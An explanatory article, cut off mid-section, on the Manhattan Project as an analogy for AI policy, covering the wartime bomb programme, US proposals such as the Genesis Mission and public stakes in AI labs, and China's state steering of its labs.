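# The Manhattan Project Analogy for AI: State Programmes, Private Labs and Government Oversight

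## What the Manhattan Project was and how it became a model for AI

The Manhattan Project was the United States government's secret programme to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army, cost about $2.2 billion at the time, and produced the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Since 2024, officials and analysts in the United States have called for a similar programme for artificial intelligence (AI) or claimed that one has already begun. The state ran the bomb project from the start, whereas private companies build today's most capable AI systems, largely with investors' money and their own revenue. The comparison therefore raises the questions of whether a government could or should take over the companies' work and how it might oversee them if it does not.

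### The project of 1942 to 1946

In 1939 some scientists began to fear that Germany was building an atomic weapon, and they pressed the US government to speed up its own research. President Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval for a bomb in January 1942 and final approval that December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The Army Corps of Engineers, which runs its construction work through regional districts, set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942, naming it after the location of its first headquarters in New York. In September the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer officer, in charge. According to the Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project*, Groves believed the war required scientists to go from laboratory research to production in record time, even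 if that meant cutting short their usual caution.

Most of the project's effort went into making fissile material for the bomb. The atoms of this material split and set off further splitting in a chain reaction, and in 1942 nobody had made enough of it for a weapon. Four production processes were still under consideration when Groves took command. Nobody could be sure whether enriched uranium or plutonium would work, so the project pursued both at once, with uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A separate laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons.

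The distribution of staff shows how industrial the project was. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) found in a once-secret Army personnel report that employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after the district's founding. At most a couple of thousand of these people worked at Los Alamos. Turnover was very high (construction workers at Hanford left at an average rate of 20% a month), so the project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946. Wellerstein estimates that close to half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

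The project's total cost of $2.2 billion equals about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The original estimate was roughly $148 million for 1942 to 1944. In its most expensive year the project took about 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP), and analysts have since used the GDP share to estimate the cost of an equivalent AI effort. The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, apparently in error. Monthly accounts from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. The 1944 sum is also about 0.4% of that year's GDP.

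In a war economy, money did not guarantee deliveries of steel, copper or machine tools. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry, oversaw a system that graded programmes by urgency, and manufacturers had to accept rated orders and schedule them accordingly. According to the Army's own account (Manhattan District, 1947), officials gave the project an unremarkable overall rating, AA-3, in July 1942 to avoid attracting attention, and raised it to AA-1 only in July 1944. From 26 September 1942, however, the district could put the overriding AAA rating on individual orders when it could justify doing so. It also obtained hundreds of special directives that moved its orders forward in factories' schedules, and it used silver in place of scarce copper. The Army's historians wrote that without its standing claim on the country's resources, "the project could not have succeeded".

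Nearly everything else about the project was secret. Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?* describes how managers divided the work into compartments and told people only what their own task required, and how the towns that the Army built for its workers did not appear on maps. Bill Wilcox, who worked at Oak Ridge, asked at his job interview what he would be working on and was told only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?* The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" for a project about which, by Groves's own account, they "remained completely in the dark". Most Americans first heard of the project when President Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

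### Company work in government plants

The Army commanded the project, but companies and universities under contract designed, built and ran the main sites, which the government paid for and owned. The best-known case is DuPont, a chemical company with long experience of making explosives. Groves wanted it to take on the entire plutonium effort. The Department of Energy's *DuPont Company* describes the firm's reluctance. Its engineers spent a week reviewing the research and found no assurance of success. Even on favourable assumptions, they thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, only a call from Roosevelt persuaded the company's president.

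Groves issued DuPont a letter of intent on 1 December 1942. Under the contract that followed, the government reimbursed DuPont's costs, protected it against losses and liabilities, and took all patent rights arising from the work. DuPont's fee was one dollar, because its leaders did not want critics to call the company a "merchant of death" again, as they had for its profits in the First World War. They insisted on complete control of the engineering, which suited Groves because he would not have to coordinate university scientists with an industrial firm. DuPont then designed, built and ran Hanford, the largest single construction project of the war. Time's *How to Make a Buck* put the plant's cost at $350 million.

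DuPont had also said from the beginning that it would not stay in the atomic weapons business. In September 1945 it asked Groves to find a replacement, and it kept to its departure date of October 1946 despite a plea from the Secretary of War. General Electric took over the plant. Because the government owned the reactors and the patents, the work could continue after DuPont left.

### The state monopoly after the war

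The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 turned wartime practice into law. It created the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency that took over the Army's programme at the end of that year and managed both military and civilian atomic energy. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country and, apart from small research installations, the facilities that produced it. The Act barred private patents on atomic weapons and created a category of "restricted data", which made information about weapons and fissionable material secret by default, whoever had produced it. In practice, a company could enter the field only as a government contractor.

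Congress loosened this regime eight years later because it wanted a nuclear power industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private firms build and own reactors under federal licence and patent civilian inventions. The government kept title to nuclear fuel until 1964 and never let private firms own nuclear weapons. So for about a decade, the United States had almost complete state ownership of a technology with large civilian uses. This model was stricter than the wartime project, and people who invoke the Manhattan Project for AI do not always say which one they mean.

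### The AI terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model may no longer qualify a year later. These models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text, images and other data how to produce useful output. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or answer a question about chemistry.

A *frontier lab* is a company that trains frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. People in the field call them labs, but they are commercial firms, or parts of them, that sell access to their models or build them into other products.

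*Training* is the process in which computers work through data and repeatedly adjust a very large set of numbers inside a model to improve its output. *Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 4 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025.

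Training produces numbers called *model weights*, which make up the trained model and are stored in a computer file. Anyone who copies the file and has enough chips can run the model without repeating the training. This makes the weights easier to carry away than anything at Hanford was.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the differences affect policy because the best-known proposal for an AI Manhattan Project sets AGI as its goal.

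### How the comparison entered policy

That proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the national security implications of trade with China. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), approved by all twelve members and sent to Congress on 19 November 2024, contains 32 recommendations. The report lists ten of these as the most important, and the first is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second threshold is higher, since a system that equalled a competent person at everything would meet the first but fall well short of the second.

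The heading covers two specific measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding to match, for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". Federal agencies usually depend on annual appropriations, so a company that builds a data centre for the government risks losing its funding. A multiyear contract reduces that risk. Congress would also direct the Secretary of Defense to assign a "DX" rating to items in the AI supply chain. DX is the top grade in the current defence priorities system, and suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, including ordinary defence orders. The AAA rating gave Groves roughly the same advantage.

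The commissioners did not specify a budget or a director, and neither measure they proposed would give the government ownership of anything, including companies, data centres and model weights. Without the heading, a reader would probably take the recommendation for an ambitious procurement programme that left the firms considerably freer than DuPont was at Hanford.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department inherited the Manhattan Project's sites, took up the comparison three months later, soon after entering office. Outside Oppenheimer's former house in Los Alamos, he described AI as the next Manhattan Project, according to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*. Later that week, on 28 February 2025, he told a news conference at Oak Ridge, "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2." WPLN's *We’re at the start of Manhattan Project 2* adds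 that he meant to promote nuclear energy there, mainly to power AI.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Energy Secretary Wright at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* describes how more than a thousand government scientists tried technology companies' models on their own research problems that day. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), Wright called this collaboration between national laboratories and technology companies "an important step". He spoke of winning a race and expanding the energy supply, and the companies appeared as partners who would keep their models. The department used the Manhattan Project comparison again for the Genesis Mission, its programme of AI for science.

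### Spending, control and danger

Both the Commission and Wright used the phrase mainly to call for more money, more electricity and faster delivery, with the race against Germany as the precedent for a race against China. According to the Department of Energy's history of the bomb, German scientists were little nearer a weapon at the end of the war than at the beginning. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4% of American GDP, the Manhattan Project's share at its peak, came to about $122 billion a year in 2025.

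Berg and Ho's definition of an AI Manhattan Project also includes consolidating the private sector's AI resources. They estimate that pooling the country's computing power would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have. But rival firms have little reason to pool their chips unless a government compels or rewards them. Used in this sense, the phrase becomes a call for state control or a prediction of it. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, forecast that the government would end up running the effort to build AGI. Berg and Ho take no position on whether such a project should happen, and they leave open how far it would rely on private companies.

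Others use the comparison as a warning, and have the weapon in mind more than the programme that built it. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, finds the nuclear analogy useful where it draws attention to the danger of giving single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. She also notes that a nuclear weapon does its damage directly, whereas the harm from a released model comes later, when people use it maliciously. On the whole she thinks that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, and she cites both the Commission's recommendation and Wright's remark as examples of how common they have become. She thinks the government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, whereas the Commission used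 the same comparison to call for a race.

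## What makes a programme state-led: who pays, who owns and who decides

People who want an AI Manhattan Project want the state to lead it, but "state-led" can mean that the state pays for the programme, owns it or makes the decisions. At Hanford the government paid for the plant, owned it, kept the plutonium and decided what to do with it. With AI, these roles can easily be divided. One party may pay for a model while another owns the company that trained it, a third stores the weights and a fourth has the power to delay the release.

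### Funding, ownership, custody and authority

*Funding* is the money or computing power used to build and run a model. Whoever pays can attach conditions, but these bind a company only as far as it needs the money. A federal contract worth 1% of a lab's revenue gives the government much less influence than the Army got by reimbursing all of DuPont's costs.

*Ownership* means holding shares in the company or title to its assets. Shareholders normally elect a board of directors, which appoints the managers who make decisions about models. A shareholder's influence is therefore indirect and depends on how many votes the shares carry.

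*Custody* means possession of the model weights, which depends on whose computers store them and who can copy them. It matters most when the parties are in dispute. A government agency that uses a model through the company's servers loses access if the company closes the account, but an agency with its own copy can physically keep running it. Custody can also be divided, since many labs rent their data centres and so store the weights on a cloud company's machines.

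*Authority* is the power to decide what people may use a model for, who gets access to it and when it is released. It may rest on a law, a contract or informal pressure. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the foreign-policy journal The Cairo Review, argues that the real dispute over AI labs is about custody and authority, and treats formal seizure as the most extreme of a wide range of controls.

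These four parts make it possible to define the usual terms more exactly.

*Nationalization* transfers ownership of a private company or its assets to the state. The state usually gains authority over decisions too, although a government can own a company and let its managers run it.

*Soft nationalization* moves authority to the state step by step while ownership stays private. Investors and customers still fund the labs, which usually keep the model weights.

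In a *national project*, the government starts a programme, pools the country's leading AI resources in it and sets its goals. The government would probably provide most of the funding, but companies could keep their shares and even their model weights.

A *public-private partnership* is a contract under which each side contributes something and keeps authority over its own property. Either side can leave when the contract ends, as DuPont did in 1946.

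### How control can grow without a takeover

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke set out the idea of soft nationalization as an alternative to forecasts of a single government project, such as Aschenbrenner's. They observe that the US government puts a high priority on keeping its military and technological lead. Private American labs will probably be among the first to build AI that affects this lead, so officials will want more say over them. But officials care mainly about particular matters, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and China's access to the technology, and can deal with these one at a time while leaving the rest of the business to the companies.

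Cheng and Katzke also think a full takeover would be impractical. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when they wrote, and had built their long-term plans around frontier models. Removing the AI lab from such a company would damage the rest of it, and shareholders would fight the attempt in court and in Congress. American policymakers have generally preferred private competition since the 1980s, and many credit it with the country's lead in AI.

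The two researchers describe thirteen sets of "policy levers" that a government could use instead of a takeover, each ranging from light regulation to something close to government control. Some levers cover how a lab is managed, what it may develop, which customers it may serve and how it uses its chips. Others cover staff, publication, cybersecurity and finance, including special taxes and the purchase of shares. A government would combine them to suit the circumstances. In the mildest of the three scenarios, foreign states hire away hundreds of American researchers. In the most severe, set in 2035, a biotech start-up finds that its AI can design viruses deadlier than any before. The government buys the start-up outright and restricts similar research everywhere else, but nationalizes no other company.

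The breadth of this account is also its main weakness. If everything from a reporting rule to the purchase of a company counts, almost anything a government does will seem to confirm the prediction. Drug companies also submit to inspection, but they aren't considered nationalized. The term is more useful if it covers only measures that move some authority over use or release from the lab to the state, and if buying the whole company is called ordinary nationalization instead.

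Cheng and Katzke's case against a takeover is also weaker if the government is alarmed. Market values and legal delay deter a government that sees AI as an ordinary industry, but one that believed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close and dangerous might quickly find the money and legal authority, as Roosevelt's did for the bomb. Cheng and Katzke reply that ownership would add little to what the state could control by other means. They also expect officials to take several years to become that alarmed and to try many of the lesser measures in the meantime. Both replies assume that the technology develops slowly enough to allow that time.

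The Cairo Review ranks similar measures from mildest to most severe. Under *visibility*, labs report on their models, computing clusters and security incidents and let officials test what they build. Under *conditional permission*, the government also gains a say over risky releases and over who may use the most dangerous capabilities. Under *operational integration*, labs run classified development work, depend on defence contracts and receive priority for chips and power, and the government directs part of their capacity. *Seizure* becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis intervenes. The essay lists four developments that could move Washington towards stronger measures: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the labs, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

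The essay's stages work better as a scale of severity than as a timetable, because its own evidence does not fit a strict sequence. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day period in which the government can examine new models before release, which belongs to the visibility stage. In the same month, the government exercised authority over release by directing a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to the essay, Anthropic had also placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations, which is a form of operational integration. Elements of three stages therefore existed together while the reporting rules that should have come first were still incomplete.

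### The Genesis Mission

The US government already has a large AI programme that it compares to the Manhattan Project. Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025, calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But its goal is of a different kind. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform that combines federal scientific data, supercomputers and AI tools, and to use it for research in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The platform will help to train *scientific foundation models* (large models for a field of science) and *agents* (AI programs that carry out a series of research steps on their own).

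The Genesis Mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who directs the mission, has set a deadline of a decade. At a conference reported in MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he put the country's research spending at $1 trillion a year. There is no agreed measure of research productivity, so it will be much harder to tell whether the mission has met its aim than it was for the wartime project.

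The order gave the mission no money of its own and made its main activities subject to congressional appropriations. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* describes the mission's funding as of late November 2026. About 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had committed a further $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and similar contributions. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft capped spending on Genesis work across three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. Berg and Ho put an AI effort on the Manhattan Project's scale at $122 billion a year, about 260 times that cap.

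Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". It also has to compete with the department's other science for money. Interviewed for Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he had earlier asked lawmakers for more money and for a bipartisan statute, because he wants the mission to outlast changes in the political climate. A later president can revoke an executive order without Congress. Groves had neither problem, since congressional leaders had given the War Department its blank cheque and the war protected the programme from cancellation.

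The companies take part on much better terms than DuPont did. By February 2026 the department's partners included Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). In October, eleven companies pledged $2.4 billion to the mission's industry consortium. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. The companies are contributing their own AI tools and computing credits rather than cash, and they gain thousands of scientists as users. Teams that receive federal awards typically keep ownership of their inventions and give the government the right to use them, whereas in the 1940s the government took DuPont's patents.

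The Genesis Mission has made visible progress as a research programme. It drew more than 5,000 proposals, which Gil called a record for the Department of Energy. In July 2026 the department announced 278 awards, worth $250 million in total, to teams from 342 institutions. The largest was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. A further round in October brought the first year's total to 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Most of the July awards went to small first-phase teams, so few scientific results are likely yet.

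The department showed the platform on video at a summit the same month. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a "Model Access Gateway" that lets a scientist at any participating institution choose a frontier model and start work without a separate purchase. So for the most capable AI, the government is a customer that passes its access on to scientists. The companies train the models, keep the weights and can change or withdraw what they offer, within the terms of their agreements.

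Some officials evidently see this dependence as a problem. In the summer of 2026 the department announced Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing that will have *open weights*, so anyone can download and run it. Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that laboratories may need to run a model on their own machines, keep one version unchanged for years and avoid permanent reliance on a company's servers. These are reasons for laboratories to hold their own copy of a model, but the department is not training this one. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* says that Arcee, a small American company, will find the computing power, prepare the data and do the training, while government scientists supply research material and judge the results.

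Genesis-Science-1 is also narrower than a frontier model. Its planned tasks include modernising old scientific code, managing simulations and analysing experiments. The national laboratories have systems on which scientists can train large models, and another start-up, Reflection AI, will supply models that the department can adapt to its own data. The mission as a whole is a public-private partnership for applying AI to science, not a government attempt to build the most capable general-purpose AI. It is also fairly small beside the private labs' own spending.

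### Shares without control

Other proposals would make the government or the public a part-owner of the labs, but part-ownership can come with little control. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for federal grants that Intel had not yet received. Under the terms Intel announced, the government has no board seat and votes with the board on most matters. It gains if Intel's value rises, but it cannot use its shares to decide what Intel makes or whom Intel sells to.

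The Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 companies, including Intel, according to a Cato Institute count cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some of these holdings are *golden shares*, which carry special rights such as a veto over particular decisions. Because a golden share can block a sale or a factory closure even when it is worth almost nothing, the size of a holding is a poor guide to the power it carries.

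On 5 June 2026 Trump extended the idea to AI. He told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the public partners in the technology, and said "It would be a beautiful thing." That morning his former AI adviser David Sacks had attacked public ownership as a step towards fusing companies with government. Sacks called it nationalization, but whether the word fits depends on terms such as the size of the stakes and their voting rights, which Trump did not specify.

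OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been making a similar case in private. In April OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and could pay the returns directly to citizens. By July he was suggesting that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report described in Moon (2026), *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. In a company valued at $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation earlier in the year, that stake would be worth $50 billion. It would carry at most 5% of the votes if all shares had equal votes. The lab would keep almost all of its authority over its models, but the government would have a financial interest in the lab's success and might be slower to impose restrictions that would lower its share price.

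Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have power as well as income. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, announced on 2 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to citizens. The fund's power would depend on how it received the shares and how many votes they carried. If existing shareholders handed over half their shares, the fund would own 50% of the company. If the company instead issued new shares equal to half the existing ones, the fund would own only a third (50 out of 150). Some technology companies, including Meta, also give their founders' shares extra votes, so even half the shares might not carry half the votes.

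If it held enough votes, Sanders's fund would partly nationalize the labs, and its directors could influence when a lab releases a model. They would still have to work through a company board, which normally owes duties to the company and its shareholders. They would also see only what managers brought to them. A safety agency with legal power to inspect models could know more and act faster without owning any shares. The public would also take on the companies' risks. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in total losses from 2023 to 2029, and describes a stake in companies that lose money on this scale as closer to a bailout than a wealth fund.

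Anthropic announced its own fund in October 2026, though it has little in common with these proposals beyond the 5% figure. The company said it would commit 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. According to The National, the fund would be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and it could receive another 2% of the shares, at the board's discretion, each time Anthropic's value rose 50% above a baseline that the company had yet to announce. The fund might give money to charities or directly to particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI.

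The fund would give neither the government nor the public any shares or votes, and Anthropic would control the spending. Its legal form would also give the company more freedom than a charitable foundation, because an American foundation must pay out at least 5% of its endowment and disclose more, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the pledge "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". If Anthropic carries out the pledge, some of the profits from AI will go to public purposes, but ownership and authority will not change.

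### How China steers its labs

Most Chinese AI labs are private. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a listed company. American advocates of a government project often cite competition with China, and some assume that the Chinese state already runs its labs. The Cairo Review instead calls the relationship between the state and the labs "state steering". The government can influence almost everything a lab needs, so it has less reason to own the lab.

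The Chinese government's most direct instrument is registration. Before offering a generative AI service to the Chinese public, a company must assess the service's security and file the model with the authorities. Officials can therefore hold up a release by refusing to accept the filing. The American order of June 2026 expressly avoided creating a standing power of this kind. However, registration was designed largely with public content in mind, and it gives officials less control over what a lab builds and uses internally.

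Investment gives a state a less coercive way to influence companies. *Guidance funds* are investment funds that central or local governments set up, often with private co-investors, to buy stakes in industries the state wants to promote. In January 2025 China created a national fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) for AI. A company can take money from such a fund and remain in private hands, with the state as one of its investors. The fund's involvement also encourages private investors, who read it as a sign of official approval.

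Computing power may matter more, because US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese labs can buy. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in computing centres. The fifteenth Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030) provides for public procurement and leasing of computing services and for national monitoring and dispatch of capacity. A lab that cannot buy enough chips therefore has a strong incentive to work on what the state considers important, even if no official orders it to.

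The Chinese authorities also restrict travel by people who work in AI. Press reports in 2025 described officials advising AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, and some DeepSeek employees giving up their passports. These limits protect trade secrets and make it harder for foreign companies to recruit staff. They probably also make it harder for Chinese labs to hire, since researchers who value contact with colleagues abroad may hesitate to join a lab that could confine them to China.

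Beijing has good reason to stop short of seizing its AI labs. They depend on scarce engineers, commercial customers, quick changes to products and contact with developers abroad, and a takeover could weaken all of these. Officials could force a lab to follow orders, but that would not keep it at the frontier if its best researchers left. The Cairo Review notes that Chinese policy documents repeatedly stress pay, the movement of staff between companies and institutes, and support for private firms. A 2025 law on the private economy reaffirms the government's commitment to private business.

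According to the essay, this calculation might change if a lab became indispensable and resisted guidance, particularly on military or security matters. Other possible triggers are a serious incident involving a model, a war or acute crisis over Taiwan, evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold, and a loss of control over computing power because labs had moved their work to foreign clusters. Even then, the essay expects tighter licensing, mandatory access and direct instructions before any transfer of ownership. This judgement deserves some caution because it concerns the intentions of a secretive government. The essay also finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in military work, but such evidence would be hard for outsiders to find.

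The Chinese state organises work on chipmaking equipment much more tightly. *Lithography* machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Export controls keep these machines out of China. In December 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype. It could generate EUV light but had not yet produced working chips. The telecoms company Huawei was coordinating companies and state research institutes across the country. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the work thought 2030 more realistic. One source called the effort China's version of the Manhattan Project.

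The comparison fits this programme better than it fits any Chinese AI lab. The government has one technical goal, to copy a machine that ASML has already built, so it knows this is possible. No single Chinese company makes all the lenses, light sources and precision parts, so somebody has to coordinate the suppliers. Secrecy also does less harm, since the machines are for Chinese factories and the builders have few foreign customers to lose. A language model, by contrast, improves partly through use by millions of people, and several labs can try different approaches at once. Because nobody knows the best design for one, the state has chosen supervised competition between labs over the central coordination it uses in this programme.

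### The definitions applied

The table sorts the main cases by the four parts of control. For physical technology, custody means possession of the plant or equipment.

| Case | Who pays | Who owns | Who has custody | Who decides on use and release | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford under DuPont | Government | Government | DuPont, in a government plant | Government | National project run by a contractor |
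| The Commission's 2024 proposal | Government contracts, alongside private money | Companies | Not specified | Not specified | Partnership or national project, depending on the contracts |
| Genesis Mission | Agencies and companies | Each party keeps its own | Companies, for frontier models | Companies for their models, the department for its platform | Public-private partnership |
| US frontier labs, mid-2026 | Investors and customers | Private shareholders | Labs and their cloud providers | Mostly the labs, with some government intervention | Early soft nationalization |
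| Intel | Investors, customers and government | Government holds 9.9% | Intel | Intel | Minority public stake |
| 5% of each lab | Investors and customers | Public funds would hold 5% | Labs | Labs | Minority public stake |
| Sanders's bill | Investors and customers | Public fund would hold a large stake | Labs | Boards that include public directors | Partial nationalization |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Corporate giving |
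| Chinese frontier labs | Investors, customers and state funds | Mostly private shareholders | Labs | Labs, within state limits | Advanced soft nationalization |
| China's EUV programme | Largely the state | Companies and state institutes | Companies and state institutes | State | National project |

American and Chinese labs fall under the same heading, but they differ in degree and in how the state acts. A Chinese lab knows before it starts that it needs official acceptance to reach the public, whereas an American lab in mid-2026 could release a model without a licence and then learn that the government objected. According to the Cairo Review, China risks steering its labs so heavily that it stifles them, while the United States risks a late and improvised intervention in a crisis.

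Possession of an AI system can also leave open who sets the rules for its use. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to classified government systems but forbade their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon contested those limits. Cloud providers can also be involved. Amazon's cloud business, which hosts Anthropic's models, reportedly alerted officials to the suspected weakness in Fable 5. Once Arcee releases the weights of Genesis-Science-1, anyone will be able to hold a copy, so neither the company nor the department will be able to recall it.

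The Commission's proposal is the hardest to classify, although it did the most to bring the Manhattan comparison into policy. Its multiyear contracts and priority for supplies partly settle who pays, but not whether a company that trained AGI with public money could sell it to anyone, or whether the government could keep a copy and forbid the sale. The programme would be a subsidised partnership if the contracts left these decisions to the company, but if the government made them, it would control the most important product of firms it did not own.

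## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

People who predict or demand a government AI project often leave part of their reasoning unstated. Their full argument is that AI resembles the atomic bomb in certain ways, and that these features explain why the US government paid for, owned and directed the bomb project but bought its trucks from carmakers. They conclude that the government will or should build the most advanced AI itself.

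In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will become "an utterly decisive military technology" and that officials will start asking, around 2026 or 2027, whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the national security journalist Ackerman (2026) uses the argument to demand that the public seize the AI companies, calling AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs.

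Both arguments rest mainly on danger. Danger gives a government a reason to control a technology, but the government can do that without building it. American companies make missiles and fighter aircraft, and the government decides who may buy them. So it matters both whether each feature held for AI in 2026 and whether that feature affects who builds the technology or only how much harm the technology could do.

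### A defined finish line

The bomb project started with most of the science done. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, written around 2019, point out that physicists had studied the atom for about half a century by 1942 and already understood fission. The remaining problems were hard but clear, such as how to separate enough uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238 and how to detonate plutonium. After the Trinity test in July 1945, everyone on the project knew it had succeeded. Martin and Halina thought AI had neither settled principles nor a clear test of success, so a crash programme would be a much riskier investment.

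The first half of their objection has weakened. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes a race in which developers rely on known mathematics and model designs and compete on refinements and access to chips. That is closer to the engineering of 1942, although developers still cannot predict from theory exactly what a larger model will be able to do.

Unlike the Manhattan Project, AI development still has no agreed end point. On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman closed the presentation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by welcoming his audience to the era of AGI, according to La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan*. By 19 November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi's *AI #195* notes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position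 in the world, so what matters is whether a country has one, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually as models improve.

This feature does affect who builds the technology. An unfinished bomb is useless, so somebody had to pay for the whole project before getting anything back. A model that falls well short of AGI can still write software that customers will pay for, and that income can fund the next model. The exception would be a model that could improve itself so quickly that its owner gained a lasting lead. Building such a model first would be a finish line, as building the bomb was, and Aschenbrenner's prediction depends heavily on something like it.

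### One customer and no civilian market

In 1942 the US government was the only lawful American customer for the atomic bomb. There was no civilian nuclear industry, so no company had reactors, trained operators or a commercial reason to acquire them. The first condition can hold without the second. A navy, for example, is the only customer for a submarine, but it can order one from a private shipyard because a shipbuilding industry already exists.

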